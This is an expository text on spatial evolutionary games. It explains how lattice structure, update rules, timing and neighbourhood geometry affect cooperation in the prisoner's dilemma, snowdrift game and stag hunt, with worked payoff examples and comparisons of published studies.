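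In the middle range, individual cells keep changing, but the overall share of cooperators stays nearly constant. It is about 0.30 without self-play and about 0.32 with it. Nowak and May matched the second figure to 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318, which they had found for the symmetrical patterns that spread from a single defector. Kolotev and colleagues tested the self-play version with 25 random starts for each of several values of b. As b passed 9/5, the average share of cooperators dropped from between 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.3, which agrees well with the earlier figure. Individual runs varied considerably on a 20-by-20 lattice and less on larger ones.

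In this range, the final share of cooperators is also largely independent of the starting share. Szabó and Fáth compare two values of b without self-play on a lattice of a million cells. At b = 1.65, the final share is nearly the same for most starting shares, but the results scatter widely when cooperators start out very rare. At b = 1.35, where patterns freeze or blink, the final share depends on the starting share.

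Cooperators have to start in a cluster to spread. If each cell begins as a cooperator with probability 0.1, the chance that a given 2-by-3 rectangle contains six cooperators is one in a million. A lattice of a million cells has about two million such rectangles, counting both orientations, so on average about two will be full. If the probability for each cell is 0.05, the expected number falls to 0.03. Other shapes can grow too, but they also quickly become rare as the probability falls, and whether cooperation survives then depends on a few chance features of the initial arrangement.

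Nowak and May described the shifting patterns as spatial chaos. May, in *Necessity and Chance*, calls sensitivity to initial conditions the defining characteristic of chaos, meaning that two almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes even though the rule involves no chance. One can test for this on a lattice by running two copies that start with a few cells different and measuring the share of cells that later differ. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) uses this kind of measure and finds chaos for b between 1.8 and 2, the range for self-play. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) traces the onset of chaos to the stability of a few small patterns of cells, and uses these patterns to explain why the onset depends on the initial share of cooperators. It also identifies conditions under which very small disturbances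 die away but larger ones sustain the chaos.

The chaos cannot last forever on a finite lattice. A 100-by-100 lattice has 2^10,000 possible arrangements, so one must eventually recur, and because the rule is deterministic, the pattern repeats from then on. Nowak says this could take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

If the simulation starts with one defector surrounded by cooperators, the pattern stays symmetrical because the rule is the same in every direction. In the middle range, the pattern grows into elaborate, carpet-like designs. Nowak calls them dynamic fractals because similar structures recur as the pattern grows. Its outline is nearly square whenever the number of rounds is a power of two. On a wrapped lattice, its edges eventually meet, and it turns into what Nowak and May called an evolutionary kaleidoscope.

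*Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* rejects the term "fractal", while Kolotev and colleagues call the boundary between cooperators and defectors a random fractal. But their estimates of the boundary's dimension approach 2, the dimension of an ordinary area, as the lattice grows. The length of the boundary is then proportional to the number of cells. Any pattern made of clusters of limited size would have this property, so this measurement alone is weak evidence of fractal structure. The thresholds and the share of cooperators do not depend on whether the pattern is fractal.

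### Why clusters survive

Clusters form in this model because strategies spread only to adjacent cells, so the players who imitate a successful cooperator are its neighbours. This happens without players recognising or seeking out their own type. Hamilton expected the same effect in populations whose members stay close to where they were born.

Cooperators in a cluster earn much of their payoff from each other. On a straight front, a cooperator earns nothing from the three defectors it touches but gets 5 from the cooperators beside and behind it. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones, so at b = 1.65 it scores 4.95, just less than the cooperator it exploits. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes*, an online tutorial, explains that cooperators' gains inside the cluster outweigh their losses along the boundary, but that cooperators remain vulnerable at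 corners and along rugged edges.

The interior of a cluster also protects its edge in a second way. At b = 2 without self-play, a defector on a straight front scores 6 and the cooperator opposite scores 5. The cooperator keeps its strategy because it copies its highest-scoring neighbour, which is a cooperator behind it with a score of 8. The cooperators' front no longer advances at this value of b, but it does not retreat until b exceeds 8/3. A 2-by-2 block has no interior to protect it and disappears as soon as b is above 3/2.

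Larger clusters have proportionally less edge. The chance that a cooperator's partner is also a cooperator, p_C, is 3/8 in an isolated 2-by-2 block, about 0.56 in a 3-by-3 block and about 0.86 in a 10-by-10 block. If the 10-by-10 block is the only one on a 100-by-100 lattice, the chance that a defector's partner cooperates, p_D, is less than 0.002. The assortment p_C − p_D is therefore about 0.85. It changes from round to round as clusters grow and break up.

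### Local and average payoffs

High assortment gives cooperators a high average payoff, but on a lattice this does not guarantee that they will spread. *More Spatial Games* (Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May, 1994) concludes that "local relative payoffs" determine the equilibria of spatial games. Players copy whoever does best nearby, and only those close to a boundary between cooperators and defectors have both types to compare. Each type's average payoff also includes players far from any boundary, whose scores have no immediate effect on the outcome.

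On a lattice, cooperators and defectors can coexist with different average payoffs. In the well-mixed snowdrift game, they coexist only when their average payoffs are equal. But in the prisoner's dilemma on a 100-by-100 lattice with b = 2 and no self-play, a single 3-by-3 block of cooperators among defectors never changes, even though the cooperators earn about 4.4 on average and the defectors about 0.006.

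Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May also found that the type with the higher average payoff can steadily decline to extinction. This happens, for example, when cooperators fill 50 adjacent columns of the same lattice, defectors fill the other 50, and b = 3. The edges wrap around, so the two types meet at two fronts. The cooperators in the two columns at the fronts score 5 and the rest score 8, for an average of 7.88. The defectors at the fronts score 9 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.36.

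The cooperators at each front can see a defector with 9 points, and no cooperator has more than 8, so they all switch to defection. The region of cooperators loses one column on each side in this way each round. After 25 rounds no cooperators are left, although in every round up to the last they earned far more on average than the defectors. If the players had compared themselves with random members of the whole population, the first round of copying would have favoured cooperation, because most of the defectors they met would have scored 0.

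The replicator equation rules out lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that players can copy anyone in the population. In Nowak and May's model, players interact with and copy only their neighbors. Cooperators can therefore earn more by clustering, but defectors can still replace those at the edge of a high-earning cluster.

A type that does well when rare can still die out. Nowak and Sigmund describe a version in which players copy a neighbour with a probability proportional to its score, instead of always copying the best. Isolated cooperators can then leave more than one successor each on average, yet cooperation disappears. Small groups of cooperators increase at first, but larger clusters grow little, and random fluctuations can eliminate them.

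## Why the regular lattice is the usual first step

Szabó and Fáth describe the square lattice, which Nowak and May used, as the most common structure in spatial models. One reason is that all sites on a regular lattice are equivalent. Every player has the same number of neighbours in the same arrangement, so if one player earns more than another, the difference comes from the strategies around them and not from a privileged position.

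Players on a regular lattice all have the same number of neighbours only if the lattice has no edges. On an ordinary grid, a player might have eight neighbours in the interior, five at the side and three in a corner. A lone defector among cooperators earns b from each neighbour, so it would score 8b in the interior but only 3b in a corner. Border sites make up 4 per cent of a 100-by-100 grid and 19 per cent of a 20-by-20 grid. Researchers usually wrap the edges, as Nowak and May did, which turns the grid into a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. Kirchkamp (1995) did this in *Spatial Evolution of Automata in the Prisoners' Dilemma* so that all neighbourhoods would have the same structure.

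Because the sites of a regular lattice are equivalent, it also doesn't matter where a new type first appears. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, note that when sites have different numbers of neighbours, a newcomer's chance of taking over the population depends on its position, even if payoffs don't affect who is copied. On a lattice of N sites, the chance without payoff effects is 1/N everywhere, which gives a single standard for judging whether selection favours the newcomer.

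Wang and colleagues defend regular networks as a baseline. In their view, an exact result that applies only to these networks is "far from being a limitation", because researchers who study a new mechanism will want to exclude irrelevant factors. For example, if players on a lattice cooperate more when they can see only some of their neighbours' payoffs, differences in the number of neighbours cannot explain it. This is a good reason to test a mechanism on a lattice first, but it does not show that the mechanism would work the same way where some individuals have many more neighbours than others.

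### Patterns, physics and fixed neighbours

Lattices are also convenient because every site has the same number of neighbours (the degree), and because a picture of a two-dimensional lattice shows clusters and fronts.

Physicists already had methods for studying lattice systems. In the Ising model of a magnet, each site of a lattice points up or down under the influence of its neighbours, much as a player cooperates or defects. *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) uses this connection to study how cooperators die out on a square lattice as the cost of cooperation rises. Just below the critical cost at which cooperators disappear, their share of the population is proportional to the difference between the actual and critical costs, raised to the power 0.57. Models of epidemics spreading across a plane have a similar exponent, so the way cooperators disappear does not depend on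 every detail of the game.

The analogy with magnets is incomplete. In the standard model of a magnet, a change that lowers the energy around one site also lowers the total energy, whereas a player who switches to a more profitable strategy can reduce the total payoff. Players who copy their neighbours also change strategy only where the two strategies meet, while the sites of a magnet can change anywhere.

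Fixed neighbours are realistic for some organisms. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, mention that ecologists use lattices to model land plants and invertebrates attached to the sea floor. Bacteria growing on a surface also interact mainly with those next to them, as do territorial animals. Axelrod's 1984 grid modelled territoriality. Kirchkamp recounts that most of the strategies that survived on it also did well when everyone met everyone. A few others did only moderately well against different strategies but did well against themselves, and survived by forming clusters.

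### Players on a ring

The simplest lattice is a ring, where each player's neighbours are the nearest players on either side. Fronts between strategies on a ring have no corners, which makes results easier to prove.

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) studies coordination games among players who choose the best reply to others' current actions but sometimes make mistakes. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) works through the model. Suppose that 100 players all hunt stag in the earlier stag hunt, where hunting stag pays 4 with a partner and 0 alone, and hunting hare always pays 3.

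If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, 25 players must switch to hare by mistake before anyone else has a reason to follow. Even if each player errs once in every 100 rounds, that many players err together in only about one round in 10^27. On a ring where players meet only the two beside them, one mistake can be enough. A stag hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour earns 2 on average and would earn 3 by hunting hare. Once two adjacent players hunt hare, neither has a reason to switch back, and hare spreads around the ring.

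Hare is the long-run outcome in both cases because returning to stag takes more mistakes than leaving it, at least 75 in the well-mixed population and 50 on the ring. The waiting time rises steeply with population size under random mixing but not on the ring. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in a large well-mixed population, while players with few neighbours may well reach the risk-dominant outcome, here hare. This prediction agrees with an experiment described in *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), in which people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant outcome, while people in fixed groups quickly settled on the one with the higher payoff.

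A strategy that spreads around a ring can stop spreading on a square lattice. In a game where two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise, A spreads from any two adjacent players on a ring with two neighbours each. On a square lattice with four neighbours each, a 2-by-2 block of A-players among B-players neither grows nor shrinks on its own. Players in the block earn 4 and would get 2 by switching, while the B-players beside it earn 3 and would also get 2 by switching. As Weidenholzer explains, A can spread further only through new mistakes at the edge of the block, although the waiting time does not depend on the size of the population.

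*Altruists, Egoists, and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked, 1998) puts a form of the prisoner's dilemma on a ring. An altruist gives each of its two neighbours a benefit of 1 at a total cost of C to itself, and an egoist gives nothing. This is the donation game with b = 1 and c = C/2. In each round, players compare the average payoffs of altruists and egoists among themselves and their two neighbours, and adopt the type with the higher average.

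At a boundary with at least three altruists on one side and at least three egoists on the other, the nearest egoist earns 1 and the one behind it earns 0, for an average of 1/2. The altruist next to the boundary earns 1 − C, so the nearest egoist becomes an altruist if C is below 1/2. The altruist then does not switch, because it and the altruist behind it average 3/2 − C, which is more than the egoist's 1. In terms of the donation game, altruism spreads if the benefit is more than four times the cost.

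Egoists then survive only in small groups. Two adjacent egoists between altruists earn 1 each and don't change. A lone egoist earns 2 and converts both its neighbours, but the resulting group of three shrinks back to one in the next round. Egoists therefore end up in groups that average at most two, separated by at least three altruists, so altruists make up at least 60 per cent of the population if they survive. Altruists almost certainly survive on a large ring with a random start, because five in a row are always enough for survival and such a row is likely to exist somewhere.

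Eshel and colleagues found that rare mutations, or random changes of type, help altruists, though they had expected the opposite. Three adjacent altruist mutants can spread through a population of egoists of any size. Altruists die out only if mutations occur in all their groups at once, which becomes less likely as the ring grows. When C is above 1/2, however, only egoists persist with mutations.

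These results depend on players averaging over their neighbours. Where an egoist and an altruist meet, the egoist earns at least 1 and the altruist at most 1 − C, so a player comparing itself with a single neighbour would always find egoism more profitable. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki give the same reason in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* for why cooperators die out on a ring under their copying rule, which compares two neighbours at a time.

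The ring can also exaggerate the effect of structure. Nakamaru and colleagues compared defectors with players of *tit-for-tat*, who cooperate at first and then repeat their partner's last move. In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat cannot spread when it is rare. On a ring of 500 players, it took over from every starting share tested, down to 10 per cent, provided the chance of meeting the same partner again was above 0.6. Results for a two-dimensional lattice fell between those for the ring and the well-mixed population. Kirchkamp observes that proofs are often limited to such simple arrangements, which makes it hard to tell which results depend on them.

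### A control for the lattice

Moving from a well-mixed population to a lattice changes two things at once. Each player now interacts with the same few partners in every round. Neighbourhoods also overlap, because two neighbours of the same player are often neighbours themselves or share another neighbour. If cooperation increases, either change could be responsible.

A random regular network gives each player fixed partners, with almost no overlap between neighbourhoods. One way to build it is to start with a lattice, pick two ties at random, say A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B. After many such swaps, everyone still has the same number of neighbours, but the grid is gone. Szabó and Fáth point out that short loops become vanishingly rare in large networks of this kind, so the ties around a player branch like a tree. If everyone has four neighbours, a large random regular network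 contains about 4.5 triangles on average, whether it has ten thousand players or a million.

| Population | Fixed partners | Overlapping neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| k new random partners in every round | no | no |
| Random regular network of degree k | yes | almost none |
| Regular lattice of degree k | yes | yes |

The case in the first row behaves like a well-mixed population when the number of players is large, so comparing it with the second row shows the effect of fixed partners. Comparing the second row with the third shows the effect of overlap.

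The second comparison does not fully isolate the effect of overlap, because swapping ties also shortens the distances between players. Two players on a wrapped 100-by-100 lattice with four neighbours each are 50 steps apart on average, but fewer than ten on a random regular network of the same size. Even so, the comparison can show that overlap does not guarantee cooperators an advantage. Hauert and Szabó found a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators do better on the random network than on the square lattice, although overlap might be expected to help them by keeping their clusters together.

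### Four, six and eight neighbours

A player on a square lattice can have four neighbours (the *von Neumann neighbourhood*) or eight (the *Moore neighbourhood*). A player on a *triangular lattice*, whose sites are the corners of a tiling of equilateral triangles, has six.

Under Nowak and May's rule of copying the highest scorer, without self-play, a cooperator on a straight front with four neighbours scores 3 and the defector opposite scores b, so cooperators advance if b is below 3. With six neighbours, the scores are 4 and 2b, so b must be below 2. With eight, they are 5 and 3b, so b must be below 5/3. *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* (2018) also reports significant differences between the two lattices in a spatial prisoner's dilemma.

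Szabó and colleagues compared three lattices on which everyone has four neighbours, to separate the arrangement of ties from their number. The square lattice has no triangles (sets of three players who are all neighbours of one another). In the *kagome lattice*, a pattern of triangles and hexagons, the triangles touch at their corners and form a connected network. The third lattice consists of groups of four players who are all neighbours of one another. Each player has one tie outside the group, so the triangles are confined to separate groups.

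The game was again the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which a defector earns b from a cooperator. A random player x compares its total payoff U_x with the payoff U_y of a random neighbour and copies that neighbour with probability

1/(1 + exp[(U_x − U_y)/K]).

Here K is the amount of noise. If the neighbour scores 0.5 more than the player, the probability that the player copies the neighbour is about 0.99 at K = 0.1 and 0.62 at K = 1. As K approaches zero, players always copy a higher scorer and never a lower one.

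On the square lattice, the highest b at which cooperators survive peaks at a noise level K of about 0.32 and falls to 1 as noise approaches zero. On the kagome lattice, this limit is 3/2 without noise and declines as noise increases. The lattice of separate groups behaves almost exactly like the square lattice, although it has more triangles than the kagome. Szabó and colleagues therefore conjecture that cooperators' survival at low noise depends on whether connected triangles span the whole system. Their preliminary results for other lattices fit this pattern.

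| Lattice | Neighbours | Neighbours shared by two adjacent players | Cooperators can survive as noise approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0 | no |
| Square | 4 | 0 | no |
| Separate groups of four | 4 | 2 within a group, 0 between groups | no |
| Kagome | 4 | 1 | yes |
| Cubic | 6 | 0 | no |
| Triangular | 6 | 2 | yes |
| Square with diagonals | 8 | 2 or 4 | yes |

A ring where each player has two neighbours on each side is an exception. It has connected triangles, but the population switches abruptly from all cooperators to all defectors as b increases.

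Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain how connected triangles help cooperation spread. Suppose the only cooperators on a kagome lattice are the three players in one triangle. Each earns 2, and each defector next to them earns b, which is less than 2. One cooperator, Ann, also belongs to a second triangle, with two defectors, Bob and Carl. If Bob copies Ann, Carl has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, but Bob's cooperation also raises Ann's payoff to 3. If b is below 3/2, Carl is likely to copy Ann, and then everyone in the second triangle cooperates.

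On a square lattice, a similar first step can endanger the cluster. Each cooperator in a 2-by-2 block earns 2. If a defector beside the block becomes a cooperator, the defector next to it along the same side has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b. The cooperator in the block facing that defector still earns 2, because the new cooperator is not its neighbour. Since 2b is greater than 2 for any b above 1, this cooperator may switch to defection.

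Which number of neighbours best supports cooperation also depends on what is held constant when lattices are compared. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, used a game in which each player forms a group of G members with its neighbours. Every cooperator in the group contributes 1 to a pool, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all members. Lattices with more neighbours need a higher r to sustain cooperation, because more players share each contribution. But when r/G, the amount each member gets from one contribution, is held constant, the order reverses. Where cooperators and defectors coexist on flat lattices, cooperation is then highest with eight neighbours, followed by six, four and three.

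The kagome lattice also has more cooperation than the square lattice in this game, although players on both have four neighbours. The cubic lattice does not fit the order for flat lattices, so adding a dimension does not have the same effect as adding neighbours. The advantage of having more neighbours does not extend to every game. In the donation game, where a cooperator gives up some of its payoff for each neighbour it helps, having more neighbours can make cooperation harder to sustain.

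## How the result depends on the game, the copying rule and the timing

On Nowak and May's lattice, players play a weak prisoner's dilemma and all copy the highest scorer at the same time. Later studies changed the game, the copying rule and the timing. Some combinations make cooperation more common on a lattice than in a well-mixed population, some make almost no difference, and some make it rarer.

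### Rules for copying and replacement

An *update rule* determines who changes strategy, when, and whom they copy. In the formulas below, π_i is the payoff player i earned from its neighbours.

- *Copy the best.* A player adopts the strategy of its highest-scoring neighbour, provided that neighbour scored more than the player did. This is Nowak and May's rule.
- *Proportional imitation.* Player i picks a neighbour j at random. If j scored more, i copies it with probability (π_j − π_i)/Φ, where Φ is a constant large enough to keep the probability at or below 1. Otherwise i keeps its strategy. In a large well-mixed population, this rule produces the replicator equation.
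- *Fermi rule.* Player i picks a neighbour j at random and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β(π_j − π_i)]). Here β is the strength of selection, the inverse of the noise K in Szabó and colleagues' formula. At β = 0 the player tosses a fair coin.
- *Death-birth updating.* A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place. Neighbour i wins with probability F_i/ΣF, where F is fitness and the sum runs over the dead individual's neighbours.
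- *Birth-death updating.* Individual i reproduces with probability F_i/ΣF, where the sum runs over the whole population. Its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

A common formula for fitness is F = 1 − w + wπ, where π is payoff and w is the strength of selection. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff, and when w is close to 0 (weak selection) payoff has little effect on fitness. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) instead uses F = exp(δπ), where δ is the strength of selection. It also multiplies the average payoff of an individual's neighbours by a number that can be positive or negative, and adds the result to π. Setting that number to zero restores ordinary death-birth updating.

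A straight front between cooperators and defectors shows how much the rules differ. On a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, in the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, a cooperator at the front scores 3 and the defector opposite scores 1.5. The table gives the chance that each of these two players changes type when its turn comes to update, or when it dies.

| Rule | Defector at the front becomes a cooperator | Cooperator at the front becomes a defector |
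|---|---|---|
| Copy the best | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional imitation (Φ = 6) | 0.06 | 0 |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Death-birth, w = 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Death-birth, w = 0.01 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

If players copy their best-scoring neighbour, the entire front of cooperators moves forward in one round. Under proportional imitation only a few defectors switch at a time, so the front becomes ragged. Under the Fermi rule and death-birth updating, the lower-scoring defectors can also replace cooperators. When selection is weak, cooperators and defectors at the front each have a chance close to 1/4 of changing type, because one in four of each player's neighbours belongs to the other type. Under birth-death updating the chances depend on fitness in the whole population, but if fitness equals payoff, the cooperator at the front is twice as likely to reproduce as the defector opposite.

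Timing is a separate choice for the first three rules. Under *synchronous* updating, all players compare scores and then switch together, which suits organisms whose generations do not overlap. Under *asynchronous* updating, one randomly chosen player at a time compares scores and switches, so the next player sees the result. Death-birth and birth-death updating normally replace one individual at a time.

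### Huberman and Glance's objection

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations with asynchronous updating, in which players update one at a time. They used a 99-by-99 grid with a single defector at the centre, and each player also played against itself. Synchronous updating produced the same symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had found, which the paper shows after 217 generations. With asynchronous updating, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations, where a generation is the time in which each player updates once on average. They report that the same happened from any starting arrangement with at least one defector.

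The scores along a straight front explain part of the difference. With eight neighbours and self-play, a defector at the front scores 3b and the cooperator opposite scores 6. For b between 1.8 and 2, where both types can expand under synchronous updating, all the defectors along the front switch together and the cooperators gain a full row. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators and score 4b, which is at least 7.2. Their best-scoring cooperating neighbours score 7, so these defectors don't switch. The new cooperator scores only 4 and switches back at its next turn. Cooperators therefore stop advancing along straight fronts, but defectors still gain at corners, where 5b is more than 9. If b were below 7/4, the neighbouring defectors would follow the first one and the front could still advance.

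Huberman and Glance argued that natural systems seldom have a global clock, although they accepted that seasons can synchronize reproduction. They also tested asynchronous updating with players who respond to out-of-date scores. Longer delays produced higher final levels of cooperation, so even their own version of the model did not always end in defection.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in the same journal in 1994, defending the benefit of spatial structure in a variety of settings. Huberman and Glance had tested only one game, with a single value of b. The most extensive test of their objection, *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008), covered a wide range of games with both synchronous and asynchronous updating. With proportional imitation, the timing made almost no difference to the outcome, or to the path towards it when time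 was measured in updates per player. With copying the best, timing made an important difference only in a small group of games near the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, including the one Huberman and Glance chose. Their result is correct for that game, but it does not show that cooperation on lattices generally depends on synchronous updating.

Timing can matter more when individuals cooperate with some probability instead of always cooperating or always defecting. In one of EvoLudo's simulations of the snowdrift game, each player inherits this probability. With synchronous updating, the average probability was about 10 per cent on a lattice, compared with 30 per cent in a well-mixed population under the same conditions. With asynchronous updating, the lattice promotes cooperation instead, according to EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*.

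### Thin clusters in the snowdrift game

Hauert and Doebeli reported in a 2004 article in *Nature* that a lattice can hinder cooperators in the snowdrift game, even though they survive in a well-mixed population. The results are easiest to follow with the payoffs rescaled so that two cooperators earn 1 each. With v = c/(2b − c), a cooperator then earns 1 − v from a defector, a defector earns 1 + v from a cooperator, and two defectors earn nothing. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − v.

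On a lattice where players use a form of proportional imitation, cooperators exceed this share only when v is small. At moderate values they fall below it, and at high values they die out. Doebeli and Hauert show the same pattern for both timings. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, estimate where extinction begins. With eight neighbours, a lone cooperator scores 8(1 − v) and each defector around it scores 1 + v. The two scores are equal at v = 7/9, where c is seven eighths of b. Above that value the lone cooperator scores less than its neighbours and cannot persist, although a well-mixed population with v just above 7/9 would still contain about 22 per cent cooperators.

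The shape of the clusters explains why cooperators do worse. In the prisoner's dilemma they survive in compact groups, but in the snowdrift game they form thin branches. For example, suppose a line of cooperators one cell wide ends among defectors, with v = 0.7. The cooperator at the tip has one cooperating neighbour and scores 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The defectors just beyond the tip touch only that cooperator and score 1.7, so they may copy it and lengthen the line. Along the sides, however, a defector touches three cooperators and scores 5.1, while the cooperators in the line score 3.8. The line can therefore grow at its tip while defectors replace cooperators along its sides. Pieces break off, and according to EvoLudo's tutorial on the 2004 article, even single cooperators can persist.

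The same line could not grow in the donation game, because the cooperator at its tip would receive one benefit and bear eight costs, while a defector just beyond it would receive one benefit and bear no cost. Cooperators in the donation game need cooperating neighbours to survive. In the snowdrift game, an individual does better by cooperating when all its neighbours defect, and by defecting when they cooperate. Both incentives lengthen the boundary between the two types, where defectors exploit cooperators.

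Fu and colleagues started simulations of the donation and snowdrift games with a small square of cooperators among defectors. Each player had eight neighbours, and strategies spread by proportional imitation. In the donation game, cooperators could spread only if c/b was below about 0.15. At 0.14, they needed an initial cluster of about 60 to survive. In the snowdrift game, the size of the initial cluster made no difference.

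Fu and colleagues described the clusters by subtracting the share of cooperators' ties that lead to defectors from the share that lead to other cooperators. For a cooperator inside a long line one cell wide, this gives 2/8 − 6/8 = −0.5. Near extinction, the measure was positive in the donation game but negative in the snowdrift game, and they call a negative value negative assortment. Their measure differs from assortment defined as p_C − p_D. If 10 per cent of the population cooperates and a quarter of cooperators' neighbours do too, their measure is negative even though cooperators meet each other more often than chance would predict.

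Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, directly compared groups on a lattice with randomly formed ones, using a five-player version of the snowdrift game. In a setting where half of a well-mixed population would cooperate, only about a third did so on the lattice, and groups with many cooperators were rarer than random grouping would produce.

### Why an earlier study found the opposite

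In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli put the hawk-dove game on a lattice and found that the share of doves, who correspond to cooperators, was often higher than in a well-mixed population. Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini, in *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks*, tried to reconcile this with Hauert and Doebeli's result by running the game under three copying rules and both timings. They used a 50-by-50 lattice where each player had eight neighbours, and ran each case 50 times.

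With proportional imitation, the lattice reduced the share of doves under both timings, as Hauert and Doebeli had found. When players copied a neighbour or kept their own strategy with probabilities proportional to payoffs, the lattice raised the share of doves if the prize was small compared with the cost of injury, and lowered it if the prize was larger. Of the three rules, only copying the best, which Killingback and Doebeli had used, clearly favoured doves under synchronous updating. Tomassini and colleagues add that Hauert and Doebeli had also found this effect but reported it only in their supplementary material.

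Scores in the snowdrift game with v = 0.4 show why the copying rule matters. A defector on a straight front scores 4.2 and the cooperator opposite scores 6.8. A defector at the corner of a large block of defectors scores 7, but the cooperator diagonally beyond it scores 7.6. If all players copy their best-scoring neighbour at the same time, every defector on the edge of the block switches and the block shrinks. A lone defector left among cooperators scores 11.2 and converts its eight neighbours, but these all switch back in the next round, so defectors remain confined to small groups. Under proportional imitation, some defectors remain when others switch. Those surrounded by cooperators earn more than any cooperator, so their neighbours continue to copy them.

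The effect changes again if players do not copy anyone. In 2005, Sysi-Aho and colleagues studied players who switch if the other move would have earned more against their current neighbours. In the snowdrift game with eight neighbours, cooperating is the better reply when fewer than 8(1 − v) neighbours cooperate. According to Roca and colleagues, the lattice then raised cooperation in one range of v and lowered it in another, the reverse of Hauert and Doebeli's pattern.

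### Five rules across the plane of games

Most of these studies varied the payoffs along a single line, which made it hard to tell whether the game or the copying rule caused a difference. Roca and colleagues set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0, then varied S, the payoff to a cooperator who meets a defector, and T, the payoff to a defector who meets a cooperator. With S between −1 and 1 and T between 0 and 2, the games fill a square made up of four equal smaller squares.

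| | T below 1 | T above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S above 0 | Harmony game: cooperation is always the better reply | Snowdrift game |
| S below 0 | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |

Roca and colleagues sampled the plane in steps of 0.05, which gives 1,681 combinations of S and T, and ran each one 100 times with 10,000 players for 10,000 rounds. Half the players cooperated at the start. Each player on a lattice had four, six or eight neighbours, and they compared each lattice with a well-mixed population and with a random regular network of the same degree. For each type of game, they averaged the final share of cooperators over that game's square of the plane.

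Three of the five rules were copying the best, proportional imitation and the Fermi rule. Under the fourth, a player compares itself with all its neighbours instead of one, so it switches more often. Under the fifth, the Moran rule, a player chooses among its own strategy and those of its neighbours with probabilities proportional to their payoffs, which are first shifted by a constant so that none is negative.

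With proportional imitation, the lattices had almost no effect on the average level of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, raised it in the stag hunt, and lowered it by a smaller amount in the snowdrift game. A rule that compares each individual with all its neighbours gave nearly the same results. The Moran rule weakened all the effects, although lattices still favoured cooperation in the stag hunt. The Fermi rule with β = 10 resembled proportional imitation. As β fell to 1 and 0.1, the results came closer to those for a well-mixed population, and the effects in the stag hunt and snowdrift game became similar in size.

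Copying the best had by far the largest effect. On lattices with six or eight neighbours, it produced almost complete cooperation in the stag hunt and clearly raised cooperation in the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma. Much of this follows from how a straight front between cooperators and defectors moves. With eight neighbours, a cooperator at the front scores 5 + 3S and the defector opposite scores 3T, so cooperators advance if T − S is below 5/3. This holds in about 94 per cent of the stag hunt square, whereas a well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of each ends in cooperation in only 50 per cent of it. In the prisoner's dilemma square, the condition holds in about 22 per cent of games, while a well-mixed population never sustains cooperation.

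The plane also clarifies the contrast between compact and branching clusters. In *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary published with Hauert and Doebeli's article, Taylor and Day (2004) wrote that the clusters change shape where the cost of cooperating equals the benefit, and called the transition perplexing. Roca and colleagues object that the payoffs change continuously across the border between the two games, so a sudden change in behaviour there would need an explanation. They found no such change in behaviour when they kept the copying rule the same.

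Hauert and Doebeli's two sets of games approach this border at points far apart. Their prisoner's dilemmas approach S = 0 and T = 1 as the cost falls towards zero, while their snowdrift games approach S = 0 and T = 2 as v rises towards 1. Their pictures of compact and branching clusters therefore come from different parts of the plane and do not show what happens when one crosses the border at a single point.

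### The contribution of triangles

Lattices and random regular networks gave similar results under every rule when players had four neighbours, but the lattices had a much stronger effect when players had six or eight. The square lattice with four neighbours has no triangles, meaning that no two of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other. On the lattice with six neighbours, two fifths of the pairs among a player's neighbours are connected, compared with three sevenths on the lattice with eight.

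Triangles help clusters of cooperators grow here much as they do on the kagome lattice. A player who copies a cooperator is usually also linked to some of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours, so it can earn enough for another player to copy it in turn.

The number of triangles also explains a disagreement between two earlier studies. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod concluded in 2001 that fixed partners mattered and the spatial arrangement did not, because random networks sustained as much cooperation as lattices. Ifti and colleagues later concluded that triangles were essential. Cohen and colleagues used lattices with four neighbours, which contain no triangles, so switching to a random network removed none. Ifti and colleagues used lattices with eight neighbours, which do contain triangles.

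Roca and colleagues also rewired about 1 per cent of the ties on their lattices at random, which creates shortcuts across the population but leaves most triangles intact. The final shares of cooperators hardly changed, although the population reached them sooner. The benefit of a lattice therefore does not depend on long distances between players.

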